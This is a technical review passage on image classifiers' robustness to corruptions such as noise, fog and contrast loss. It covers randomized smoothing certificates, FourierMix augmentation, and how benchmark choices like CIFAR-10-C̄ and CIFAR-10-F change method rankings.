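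Most of the drop in average accuracy on noise comes from impulse noise, where accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Accuracy on Gaussian, shot and speckle noise changed by 0.3 points or less. All four add strong high-frequency changes, so the frequency band alone cannot explain why accuracy fell sharply only on impulse noise.

The average covers 19 corruption types, the standard 15 plus the benchmark's four extras. On the standard 15 alone, the gain shrinks to 0.18 points. If the 19-type average included one more corruption on which the method loses as much as it does on impulse noise, the gain would become a loss of 0.12 points. The published table doesn't report variation between training runs, so a gain this small may also be due to chance.

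The same table contains a much larger reversal. Ranabhat and colleagues compared their two methods with a push-pull network, which borrows a form of inhibition from the visual system. The other method, supervised contrastive training, teaches the network to represent images of the same category similarly. The last column below leaves out the four noise types.

| Model | All 19 types | 15 types without noise |
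|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 68.3% | 72.8% |
| Low-pass penalty | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Supervised contrastive training | 69.1% | 73.9% |
| Push-pull network | 70.3% | 71.6% |

The push-pull network ranks first when the average includes noise and last when it does not. Its 14-point advantage over the ordinary network on four noise types outweighs its lower average on the other fifteen corruptions.

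## Certified defences that fail on low-frequency corruptions

A certified defence proves that no sufficiently small change to a given image can alter the classifier's answer. This is stronger evidence than the scores in the previous sections, which count mistakes on a fixed set of images. Randomized smoothing, the main certified defence for large networks, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. Its classifiers normally train on images with Gaussian noise, and their guarantees shrink sharply on foggy and low-contrast images.

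### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, records the base classifier's answer, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer on a noisy copy and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within a distance

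$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

of the original. This is the certified radius. The distance is the norm of the change, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$.

Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog" and 5% "deer". Then $R=0.125\times(1.28+1.64)=0.37$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a change of this size could alter one value by 0.37 or all of them by about 0.007, less than two steps on the usual 256-step scale. The noise is much larger, with a typical norm of $0.25\sqrt{3072}\approx13.9$.

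The proof considers the worst possible base classifier. Suppose an attacker moves the image by a distance $d$, and we know only that the classifier has $p_A=0.9$. The most vulnerable classifier has a straight decision boundary at right angles to the move, and its probability of returning "frog" falls to $\Phi(1.28-d/\sigma)$. With $\sigma=0.25$, this is 68% at $d=0.2$ and 50% at $d=0.32$, where the majority can change. If we also know that the runner-up has only 5%, the radius increases to 0.37.

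Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top answer and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit for $p_A$. The chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1%. They use the lower limit as $p_A$ and set $p_B=1-p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the lower limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the radius is only about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 when $\sigma=0.25$.

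The choice of formula matters more on corrupted images, where the classifier's predictions are often spread over several classes. With $p_A=0.45$ and $p_B=0.20$, the two-probability formula gives a radius of 0.09, but the simplified one certifies nothing. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the difference between the formulas is larger at higher noise levels.

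The usual summary is the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over all test images, with wrong answers and abstentions counted as zero. If four images have radii of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 but the last answer is wrong, the ACR is 0.3. Counting the zeros is important. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020), raising $\sigma$ from 0.12 to 3.00 increased the average radius of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from 0.34 to 1.80, but the average over all images rose to about 0.5 and then fell to 0.32. For a corruption benchmark, mACR averages the ACR over the corruption types.

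### Why smoothing needs noise training

The radius formula holds for any base classifier, but a large radius requires one whose predictions are consistent on noisy images. A clean training set contains no such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, using the same $\sigma$ as for smoothing.

The guarantee covers a ball around the image that extends equally far in every direction, including along a wave of any frequency, so it has no frequency bias itself. The bias enters through $p_A$, because the base classifier can use only what the noise leaves visible. For the idealised photograph of the earlier sections, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ has more power than the picture at every frequency above about 7 cycles on a 32-pixel image, where the maximum is 16. With $\sigma=0.5$ on a 224-pixel image, the crossover is at about 20 cycles out of a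 maximum of 112.

Unlike an ordinary model trained with Gaussian augmentation, a smoothed classifier adds noise to images at test time too. The noise hides most fine detail, even if the base classifier could otherwise use it, so the smoothed classifier has to rely on low frequencies, where fog and contrast changes are strongest.

Training the classifier on noise is not the only option. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, build on a method that places a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The classifier then receives

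$$x+\sigma(\varepsilon-\tilde\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise that smoothing added, in units of $\sigma$, and $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the diffusion model's estimate of it. The estimate is imperfect, so the classifier sees images that differ from the clean ones it trained on. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, this difference grew with $\sigma$. Hedayatnia and colleagues reduced the damage by training the classifier on especially harmful denoising errors. A denoiser can only guess the detail that noise has hidden, so this approach may well share the dependence on low frequencies, but their benchmarks of ordinary test images do not settle that.

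### Certified radius on corrupted images

In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (2022), the retitled, published version of their 2021 paper, Sun, Mehra and colleagues measured how certified guarantees change when the test image is already corrupted. They used ResNet-110 networks with $\sigma=0.25$ on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks with $\sigma=0.5$ on ImageNet, with the same $\sigma$ in training and certification. Certifying an image takes about 100,000 classifications, so they tested 500 CIFAR-10 images or 350 ImageNet images for each corruption and severity.

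They sorted the corruptions into the high-, middle- and low-frequency groups of five described earlier, with pixelation and JPEG compression in the high-frequency group alongside the noises. The table gives the ACR on CIFAR-10 for three training methods. SmoothAdv combines Gaussian noise with adversarial training, and MACER adds a training objective that directly enlarges the certified radius. The band averages for these two are calculated from the results for each corruption.

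| Training | Clean | High | Mid | Low | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.325 | 0.222 | 0.175 |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.436 | 0.344 | 0.232 | 0.185 |

The Gaussian baseline loses 6% of its clean average certified radius (ACR) on high-frequency corruptions and 35% on low-frequency ones. SmoothAdv and MACER have larger radii throughout, but they lose a slightly greater share on low-frequency corruptions (37% and 36%, respectively).

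On ImageNet, the Gaussian baseline's ACR falls from 0.600 on clean images to 0.385, 0.228 and 0.155 on the high-, middle- and low-frequency groups. On fog it is 0.013, which is almost no guarantee. The difference between the datasets is partly due to the benchmark, because the mildest fog changes pixels far more in ImageNet-C than in CIFAR-10-C.

Sun and colleagues made Fourier heat maps in which each cell shows the average certified radius (ACR), instead of the error rate, on images with a single wave added. They used waves with a norm of 4 and 200 images per cell. On CIFAR-10, all three training methods had an ACR below 0.3 at low to middle frequencies and a high ACR near the edges of the map, where the frequencies are highest.

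These maps suggest that noise training protects a model by teaching it to ignore high frequencies. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.25$ typically has a component of only about 0.25 along any single wave, so a wave with a norm of 4 is about 16 times as large as the training noise in that direction. The model therefore can't have learned to tolerate such large high-frequency waves by seeing them in training.

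### How much of the loss comes from frequency

Sun and colleagues tested whether low-frequency corruptions simply make images harder to recognise. They used three leading models that have good accuracy on corrupted images but no certificates. The models' accuracy stayed high on all three groups and at every severity, so the low-frequency images still contain enough information to identify the object.

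That check does not show that a large certified radius is still possible, though. Smoothing adds a fixed amount of noise, and a loss of contrast weakens the image beneath it. If the remaining contrast is $c$ and the average brightness is $m$, the base classifier receives

$$m+c(X-m)+\sigma\varepsilon=m+c\left[(X-m)+\frac{\sigma}{c}\varepsilon\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is a full-contrast image with stronger noise. A half-contrast image with $\sigma=0.25$ is therefore as hard to classify as a full-contrast image with $\sigma=0.5$, but its certified radius is only half as large because the formula still multiplies by 0.25.

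In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, a different team (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reports an ACR of 0.56 for Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$. Halving the contrast halves this to 0.28, so even a model trained specifically for half-contrast images would have an ACR about 39% below the baseline's 0.461 on clean images. The same argument applies to fog, which also reduces contrast.

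The individual results fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the Gaussian baseline has an ACR of 0.439 on brightness, 0.394 on snow and 0.347 on frost. Their average of 0.393 is better than the middle group's 0.353, so the low group ranks last only because of fog and contrast.

CROWN-IBP, a certified defence that does not use random noise, shows nearly the same pattern in the supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*. It calculates, layer by layer, how far a change to the input could alter the network's output. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images for which the smaller ResNet-18 network gives a correct answer that withstands a change of 0.25.

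| Defence | Clean | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 39.1% | 37.0% | 34.2% | 24.9% |
| Smoothing with Gaussian training | 65.0% | 61.6% | 52.9% | 42.8% |

CROWN-IBP loses 36% of its clean score on the low-frequency group, and randomised smoothing loses 34%. CROWN-IBP doesn't train on Gaussian noise, so noise training can't be the whole cause. Training against small worst-case changes may create a similar frequency bias, as adversarial training does. Lower contrast also brings images of different categories closer together, whatever the defence.

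Frequency bias still seems to be part of the cause. The waves in the heat maps do not change the photograph's contrast, apart from any clipping, yet the guarantees also shrink there at low frequencies. The evidence supports a general weakness to low-frequency changes, plus an additional loss on fog and contrast that better training could only partly remove.

### Rankings that change between lists

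Sun and colleagues also trained smoothed models with AutoAugment and AugMix, the two mixtures of image transformations from earlier sections. Training still required Gaussian noise, which they added to half of the images in each batch. For some models, they also used a consistency loss, which penalises different predictions for different versions of the same image. The table shows CIFAR-10 results on the standard corruptions and on CIFAR-10-C̄, a set of ten corruptions chosen to be dissimilar to the standard ones.

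| Training | Clean ACR | CIFAR-10-C mACR | CIFAR-10-C̄ mACR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.314 |
| AutoAugment | 0.411 | 0.372 | 0.304 |
| AugMix | 0.452 | 0.385 | 0.341 |
| Gaussian noise, consistency loss | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.393 |
| AutoAugment, consistency loss | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.346 |
| AugMix, consistency loss | 0.518 | 0.430 | 0.382 |

AutoAugment beats the Gaussian baseline on CIFAR-10-C but loses to it on CIFAR-10-C̄. Sun and colleagues attribute this to AutoAugment's limited range of frequencies and the overlap between its transformations and the standard corruptions.

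The results for individual corruptions make that explanation doubtful. On "ripple", AutoAugment has an ACR of 0.248 and the baseline has 0.365. Without that corruption, AutoAugment would lead by 0.310 to 0.309. Its ripple score is also unusually low, since every other CIFAR-10 model in the comparison reaches at least 0.365, including AutoAugment with the consistency loss (0.402). The reversal therefore depends on one corruption out of ten and is weak evidence about frequency.

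The frequency trade-off is clearer on ImageNet-C. All three models in the next table use the ordinary consistency loss. FourierMix is Sun and colleagues' own augmentation.

| Training | Clean | High | Mid | Low | ImageNet-C overall | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.736 | 0.581 | 0.382 | 0.220 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| AugMix | 0.717 | 0.550 | 0.387 | 0.238 | 0.391 | 0.379 |
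| FourierMix | 0.751 | 0.564 | 0.389 | 0.242 | 0.399 | 0.413 |

Gaussian noise narrowly beats AugMix overall, although it loses in two of the three frequency bands, because its lead in the high band is larger than its two deficits combined. Replacing one typical high-frequency corruption with a typical low-frequency one would make the two methods tie, and a second such replacement would put AugMix ahead. On CIFAR-10-C, Gaussian noise with the consistency loss also wins overall, by 0.439 to 0.430, but loses the low band by 0.346 to 0.357.

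The ACR adds a further bias because it rises much more with improvement on easy images than on hard ones. Sun, Mao and colleagues calculate that raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the radius from $2.3\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$, as large a gain as raising $p_A$ from zero to 0.76. On CIFAR-10, they found that models trained with methods designed to raise the ACR, including a consistency loss, classified fewer images correctly than models trained with plain Gaussian noise. The gains in ACR came from images the models already classified confidently.

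A classifier that predicts the same class for every image can have a respectable ACR. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.25$, it would be right on a tenth of the images and receive the maximum radius of 0.95 on each of those, for an ACR of about 0.095. No corruption would change this, because the classifier ignores the image. The Gaussian baseline's ACR on contrast is not much higher, at 0.137.

The number of noisy copies can also change which classifier has the higher ACR. In an example by Sun, Mao and colleagues with two equally common categories and $\sigma=1$, one classifier always gives the same answer and another is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 50 copies per image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 copies its ACR is lower, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it is higher again, 0.913 against 0.909. They recommend reporting the whole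 distribution of $p_A$ instead of the ACR.

### FourierMix

Relative to the photograph, Gaussian noise changes fine waves far more than slow ones. FourierMix changes all waves in proportion to their strength. It takes the Fourier transform of a training image and alters the amplitude $A$ and phase $P$ of each wave:

$$A'(u,v)=A(u,v)\,(1+a),\qquad P'(u,v)=P(u,v)+b$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the wave's frequencies across and down the image. The random number $a$ is drawn uniformly from between $-s_A$ and $s_A$, and $b$ comes from a normal distribution cut off at $\pm s_P$. On CIFAR-10, $s_A$ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 and $s_P$ from 15 to 45 degrees. The cut-off keeps the object recognisable, because phase carries most of an image's meaning. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues allow phase changes of up to 135 degrees at the strongest setting, since larger images tolerate more.

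In the four-by-four picture from the earlier sections, the slow wave has a coefficient of 0.15 and the pixel-to-pixel alternation has one of 0.05. With $s_A=0.2$, the slow wave's amplitude varies between 0.12 and 0.18, and the alternation's varies between 0.04 and 0.06. Gaussian noise would disturb both coefficients by the same typical amount, so its effect relative to the coefficient's size would be three times as large for the alternation as for the slow wave.

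After transforming the image back to pixels, FourierMix blends it with a randomly rotated, shifted or otherwise geometrically altered copy. It combines several such blends with random weights and mixes the result with the original image.

Sun and colleagues pair this with a two-level consistency loss. For each training image they use the original and two FourierMix versions, and they add noise to each version twice. Let $q_{j,i}$ be the predicted probabilities for version $j$ with noise sample $i$, let $q_j$ be their average over the noise and let $q$ be the average over all versions. With $k=2$ altered versions and $s=2$ noise samples, the penalty is

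$$L=\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{j=0}^{k}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q_j\Vert q)+\frac{\eta}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\mathrm{KL}(q_{j,i}\Vert q_j)\right]$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. The first term makes the model treat the three versions alike, and the second makes it treat noisy copies of one version alike. The weights are $\lambda=40$ and $\eta=10$ on CIFAR-10.

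With both parts, mACR on CIFAR-10-C rises 27%, from the Gaussian baseline's 0.363 to 0.460. ACR rises from 0.187 to 0.275 on fog and from 0.137 to 0.220 on contrast. Most of the mACR gain comes from the consistency loss. FourierMix without one reaches an mACR of 0.388, while an ordinary consistency loss gives 0.439 with Gaussian noise and 0.444 with FourierMix.

A consistency loss can raise the ACR without making more answers correct, so it is useful to also count correct answers certified at a fixed radius. At a radius of 0.25, Gaussian training certified correct answers for 53.4% of CIFAR-10-C images, and FourierMix did so for 60.3%. On the low group, the share rose from 44.6% to 52.2%. The improvement therefore isn't confined to images that already had large radii.

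On ImageNet-C, FourierMix leads Gaussian noise by only 0.004 when both have the ordinary consistency loss. Its larger lead on ImageNet-C̄ comes from two of the ten corruptions, brown noise and plasma noise, which are strongest at low frequencies. ACR rises from 0.395 to 0.544 on brown noise and from 0.113 to 0.227 on plasma noise. Averaged over the other eight, FourierMix is slightly behind. The low-frequency gains fit a method designed to widen frequency coverage, but the benchmark average depends heavily on how many low-frequency corruptions are included.

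Sun and colleagues propose both this remedy and a new test set, CIFAR-10-F, whose noise is centred on chosen frequencies. They note that the test noise and the training augmentation have different formulas and look different. Still, both are built to cover the spectrum evenly, so CIFAR-10-C̄, which other researchers designed, is a more independent check. On that test set, FourierMix with the two-level loss reaches 0.419, against 0.393 for AugMix with the same loss.

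Sun and colleagues tried two methods that adapt a trained network using 500 corrupted test images, but neither helped. The mACR of the Gaussian baseline fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 with one method and 0.357 with the other.

### What a guarantee on a corrupted image covers

A certified radius of 0.3 on a foggy photograph means that any further change with a norm below 0.3 won't change the smoothed classifier's answer, but that answer may be wrong. The average certified radius (ACR) counts wrong answers as zero, which is possible because the tester knows the labels. A deployed system has no labels to check against, so it can give a wrong answer a large radius. The guarantee covers thicker fog only if the extra fog changes the image by a norm of less than 0.3.

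A guarantee on the clean photograph does not cover its corrupted versions if the corruption exceeds the certified radius. The pixel changes reported in the previous section imply a typical norm of about 2.7 for the mildest fog on CIFAR-10-C, 2.2 for mild Gaussian noise and 1.5 for the mildest JPEG compression. All three exceed 0.95, the largest radius the procedure can certify at $\sigma=0.25$. Smoothed models handle noise well because of their training, not because of the certificate.

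Several researchers have tried to certify robustness to the corruption itself. In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) randomise the corruption's severity instead of the pixels, so the certified radius is a range of severities. For Gaussian blur, this follows almost directly from Cohen and colleagues' argument, because two Gaussian blurs in a row make another Gaussian blur. Pixelation and zoom blur lack this property, so Hao and colleagues train a network to imitate the corruption and add further noise inside it. The guarantee then also depends on how accurately the network imitates the real corruption, though they conclude that the error is negligible in practice.

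Certifying a model against a specific corruption gives a more useful guarantee, such as the same answer for any blur up to a stated strength, but someone has to choose the corruption in advance. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, need only pairs of clean and corrupted images. They train a generator that turns a clean image and a short list of numbers into a corrupted image, then apply smoothing to those numbers. When trained on the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the generator can also interpolate between them. The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce within the certified range, so it may not cover a corruption unlike the training examples.

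*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, 2022) proves a lower bound on a model's accuracy over a whole set of images under changes such as shifts in colour, brightness and saturation. The change can vary from image to image as long as the overall shift stays within a limit. This guarantee is closer to what a corruption benchmark measures, since it concerns average accuracy and correct labels.

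In the more recent *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) argue that equal noise in all directions matches natural variation poorly. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images, measure how these vary, and add more noise in the directions where the variation is large. The certified region becomes an ellipsoid that extends furthest in those directions. Natural images vary most at low frequencies, so this noise probably has most of its energy there, whereas ordinary smoothing spreads its noise equally across frequencies.

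Niazi and colleagues tested this on face photographs from the CelebA dataset, with a model that recognises smiles. At $\sigma=0.5$, 92% of the new method's answers were correct and certified, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing, whose answers collapsed to "no smile" at high noise levels. The comparison favours the new method because the researchers did not retrain the model on noise, which ordinary smoothing depends on, and because the same $\sigma$ produces changes of different sizes in the two methods. The main results come from only 100 test images.

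Certified accuracy fell when the test faces had a feature missing from the training faces, and it fell most for eyeglasses, high cheekbones and the absence of a beard. These are changes in content, so they don't show whether the new noise would preserve guarantees under fog or low contrast. Niazi and colleagues caution that the method suits aligned images such as these faces better than ordinary photographs, where an object can appear anywhere in the frame and similar scenes may differ greatly pixel by pixel.

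## Test sets built to cover other frequencies

A benchmark that mostly tests some frequencies can miss a model's weaknesses at others. Researchers have therefore built sets of unfamiliar corruptions, added noise to one frequency band at a time across the spectrum, and searched for the frequency changes that most harm a particular model's performance.

### Corruptions chosen to be unfamiliar

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built ImageNet-C̄ and CIFAR-10-C̄ to test whether methods that do well on the standard corruptions also help with different ones. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online, including warps, blurs, colour distortions, added noise and patterns that cover parts of the picture. Each comes in ten severities, all mild enough for people to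 recognise the picture.

Of the 30, they kept the ten least like the standard corruptions. They measured likeness with an ordinarily trained network. Let $h(x)$ be the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer, just before it chooses a label for image $x$. A corruption $t$ then has the features

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(t(x))-h(x)\right]$$

which describe the average change it causes inside the network. The distance between two corruptions is the length of the difference between their features. For a candidate set $N$ and the standard set $S$, the distance is

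$$d(N,S)=\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{c\in N}\;\min_{c'\in S}\;\lVert\phi(c)-\phi(c')\rVert$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are each one corruption at one severity. Because of the minimum, a new corruption has to be far from every standard one. If its distances to noise, blur and fog are 6, 9 and 2, it counts as 2.

Harsh corruptions tend to lie far from everything else, so selecting for distance alone would probably pick the harshest ones. Mintun and colleagues therefore considered only sets on which an ordinarily trained model's average error was within one percentage point of its error on the standard benchmark. They drew 100,000 such sets, ranked the corruptions by how much each added to the distance, and repeated this several times before keeping the top ten.

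The two new test sets share blue noise, brown noise, a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, sparkles and inverse sparkles. ImageNet-C̄ also has plasma noise, Perlin noise, single-frequency waves, concentric sine waves and caustic refraction, which resembles a view through rippling water. CIFAR-10-C̄ instead has circular motion blur, lines, ripples, a pinch-and-twirl warp and transverse chromatic aberration, which misaligns the colours.

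Mintun and colleagues decided how they would select corruptions before looking at any augmentation results, so they did not choose them to make particular methods fail.

### How much of each improvement survives

The table gives error rates on the two ImageNet test sets. Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of each training image. The last column, calculated from the published errors, is each method's improvement on ImageNet-C̄ divided by its improvement on ImageNet-C, both measured against ordinary training.

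| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Change | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | −0.4 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | +0.7 | 65% |
| Stylized images added | 52.4% | 55.8% | +3.4 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | +7.3 | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | +3.2 | 60% |
| Adversarial noise (ANT) | 48.8% | 53.9% | +5.1 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | +4.4 | 58% |
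| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | +7.3 | 55% |

Every augmentation has a higher error on the new set, although ordinary training gives the same error on both sets. Comparing the increases can mislead when the methods start from different error rates. Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix both rise by 7.3 points, but the combination keeps more than half of its improvement over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its own.

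Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation for their robustness. Three had lower errors on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C, by 2.3 to 3.4 points, and the other two had slightly higher errors. The new corruptions are therefore unlikely to be harder for every good model. Mintun and colleagues' explanation, which the next section examines, is that an augmentation helps with corruptions that resemble it.

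The ranking of the methods also changes. Patch Gaussian beats AutoAugment by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but loses to it by 0.9 points on ImageNet-C̄. Its error is lower than AutoAugment's on CIFAR-10-C (17.0% against 19.4%) but higher on CIFAR-10-C̄ (23.8% against 21.0%). AugMix has the lowest error of the three on both CIFAR sets, with 11.1% on CIFAR-10-C and 16.0% on CIFAR-10-C̄.

These reversals depend largely on a few corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C̄, most of the gap comes from chromatic aberration, where Patch Gaussian has an error of 59.5% and AutoAugment 31.8%. Without that corruption, the two would be almost level, at 19.9% and 19.8%. On ImageNet-C̄, leaving out blue noise and the checkerboard would bring both methods within 0.2 points of ordinary training, with Patch Gaussian slightly ahead. Ten corruptions are too few to settle which method is better on unfamiliar corruptions in general.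 The loss of Patch Gaussian's large lead is a more reliable result than the new ranking, because it does not depend on any one of these corruptions.

The distance measure also selected at least one corruption that resembles a standard one. Blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise, yet the measure placed them far apart, perhaps because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may have failed here. On blue noise, all the augmentations did much better than ordinary training, with ANT cutting the error from 68.6% to 35.8%, but on inverse sparkles no method reduced the error by more than about two percentage points.

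### Low and middle frequencies in the new sets

These corruptions were selected without reference to frequency. Sun and colleagues later plotted the amplitude spectra of the CIFAR-10-C̄ corruptions at severity 3 and found that most were centred in the low and middle frequencies. Switching from the standard set to the new one therefore changes the corruptions' frequency content as well as their appearance.

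Results on individual corruptions suggest that this difference in frequency matters. Plasma, brown and Perlin noise all add smooth, cloudy patterns. For Mintun and colleagues' ImageNet models, the table compares the average error over these three corruptions with the errors on two that contain finer detail or regular waves.

| Training | Three smooth noises | Blue noise | Single-frequency waves |
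|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 45.5% | 54.8% | 78.8% |
| DeepAugment | 46.9% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary | 47.8% | 68.6% | 79.0% |
| AugMix | 47.8% | 43.2% | 67.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.2% | 60.3% | 76.7% |
| Adversarial noise (ANT) | 50.6% | 35.8% | 63.7% |

The two methods that train on noise do worse than ordinary training on all three smooth patterns, by 0.3 to 3.8 points, and better on the other two corruptions. Yin and colleagues found the same trade-off with fog and contrast. Here it appears with additive noise, so a loss of contrast cannot be its only cause. ANT and DeepAugment are each a single published model with its own training settings, so small differences in their rows mean little.

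Mintun and colleagues offer a similar explanation for training with added stylized images. This training may help mostly with high-frequency corruptions, and ImageNet-C̄ has fewer of those.

Sun and colleagues found that the ranking of leading models also changes with the test. They compared the accuracy of three of the best CIFAR-10-C models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, across existing benchmarks and types of corruption. One model came from the work on AugMix and the other two from research on adversarial robustness. No model was best on every test. The comparison used ordinary accuracy, so the changes in rank are not due to the peculiarities of certified radii. However, three models are a small sample, and models at the top of a leaderboard often differ so little that modest changes can reorder them.

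### CIFAR-10-F

Sun and colleagues responded with a test set in which the designer controls the frequency. CIFAR-10-F adds random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, and the amplitude of the noise at frequency $f$ is

$$A(f)=\frac{P(f)}{\left(|f-f_c|+1\right)^{\alpha}}\;u$$

Here $f$ counts cycles across the image in any direction, and $f_c$ is the centre frequency. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the noise fades away from $f_c$. The factor $u$ varies randomly between 0.8 and 1.2. $P(f)$ follows the amplitude of the clean image, within an upper and a lower limit, so frequencies that are strong in that image receive more noise. Each wave gets a random phase. The noise is then rescaled to a fixed norm $\epsilon$ and added to the image.

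The centre takes the values 1 to 16, the exponent is 0.5, 1, 2 or 3, and the norm is 8, 10 or 12. This gives $16\times4\times3=192$ test sets. Sun and colleagues made the same collection for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

Yin and colleagues used filtered noise that started at either the lowest or the highest frequencies, whereas testers who can set a centre frequency can target the middle of the spectrum.

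How well each set isolates its band depends on the exponent. The table shows this for noise centred on 8 cycles, using the idealised photograph whose amplitude falls as $1/f$. The calculation leaves out the limits on $P(f)$ and includes only energy between 1 and 16 cycles.

| Exponent $\alpha$ | Amplitude factor one cycle from the centre | Energy at 7–9 cycles | Energy at 1–4 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
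| 0.5 | 0.71 | 33% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 65% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 96% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.13 | over 99% | under 1% |

With the smallest exponent, the noise has more energy at 1 to 4 cycles than around its nominal centre, because the photograph is so strong at those low frequencies. An average over all 192 sets therefore leans towards low frequencies, even though the centres are evenly spaced. A tight upper limit on $P(f)$ would reduce the low-frequency excess. The sets with exponents of 2 and 3 are the right ones for finding a weakness in a particular band.

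The noise in CIFAR-10-F is also strong. Even the mildest is about one and a half times as large as the harshest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C, which has a typical norm of about 5.4 based on the pixel changes given earlier. A model could therefore handle weaker noise at a given frequency well and still do badly on CIFAR-10-F.

### Where the curves cross

Sun and colleagues tested the smoothed classifiers from the previous section on CIFAR-10-F and plotted the average certified radius (ACR), averaged over the three noise sizes, against the centre frequency. The curves for AugMix and Gaussian training, both with the ordinary consistency loss, cross in the middle of the spectrum. They describe AugMix as leaning towards low frequencies, which fits their CIFAR-10-C results, where it led only in the low band.

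A single average would hide this crossing and rank one curve above the other, and the ranking would depend partly on which centre frequencies were chosen. With exponents of 2 and 3, the curve also shows a weakness at low-to-middle frequencies, where the radii dip. The 15 standard corruptions could only suggest this weakness, because they also differ from one another in ways unrelated to frequency.

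Gaussian training did worse relative to the other methods on CIFAR-100-F than on CIFAR-10-F. The noise follows the same formula in both, so a method's frequency profile on one set of photographs does not automatically carry over to another.

FourierMix, the augmentation that Sun and colleagues designed to cover the spectrum, shows no marked weakness in any band. The table gives the percentage by which its average radius exceeds AugMix's when both use the two-level consistency loss.

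| Images | Standard set (C) | Dissimilar set (C̄) | Band noise (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.8% | 7.6% | 16.0% |

FourierMix scores highest on all three test sets, but its lead is about twice as large on the one its own designers made. Although their formulas differ, the method and that test set both change each frequency roughly in proportion to its strength in the clean photograph. The smaller leads on the other two sets are therefore the better estimate of how much FourierMix helps with corruptions its designers did not make.

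### Does band noise resemble anything real?

One objection to CIFAR-10-F is that no camera or weather produces such noise. Sun and colleagues reply that power-law noise with exponents up to 3 occurs in many natural signals and man-made processes. This answers the objection only for the sets with the lowest centres, because power-law noise in nature is usually strongest near zero frequency and fades as frequency rises. The existence of such noise is not evidence for noise that peaks at 12 cycles and fades on both sides.

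Some real faults, such as stripes from a faulty sensor or moiré patterns in photographs of screens, lie in narrow frequency bands. But these patterns usually run in particular directions, while the noise in CIFAR-10-F runs in all directions. CIFAR-10-F also contains nothing like blur, which removes detail, or fog, which both weakens the photograph and adds to it. A model could therefore score well on all 192 sets and still fail on blurred pictures.

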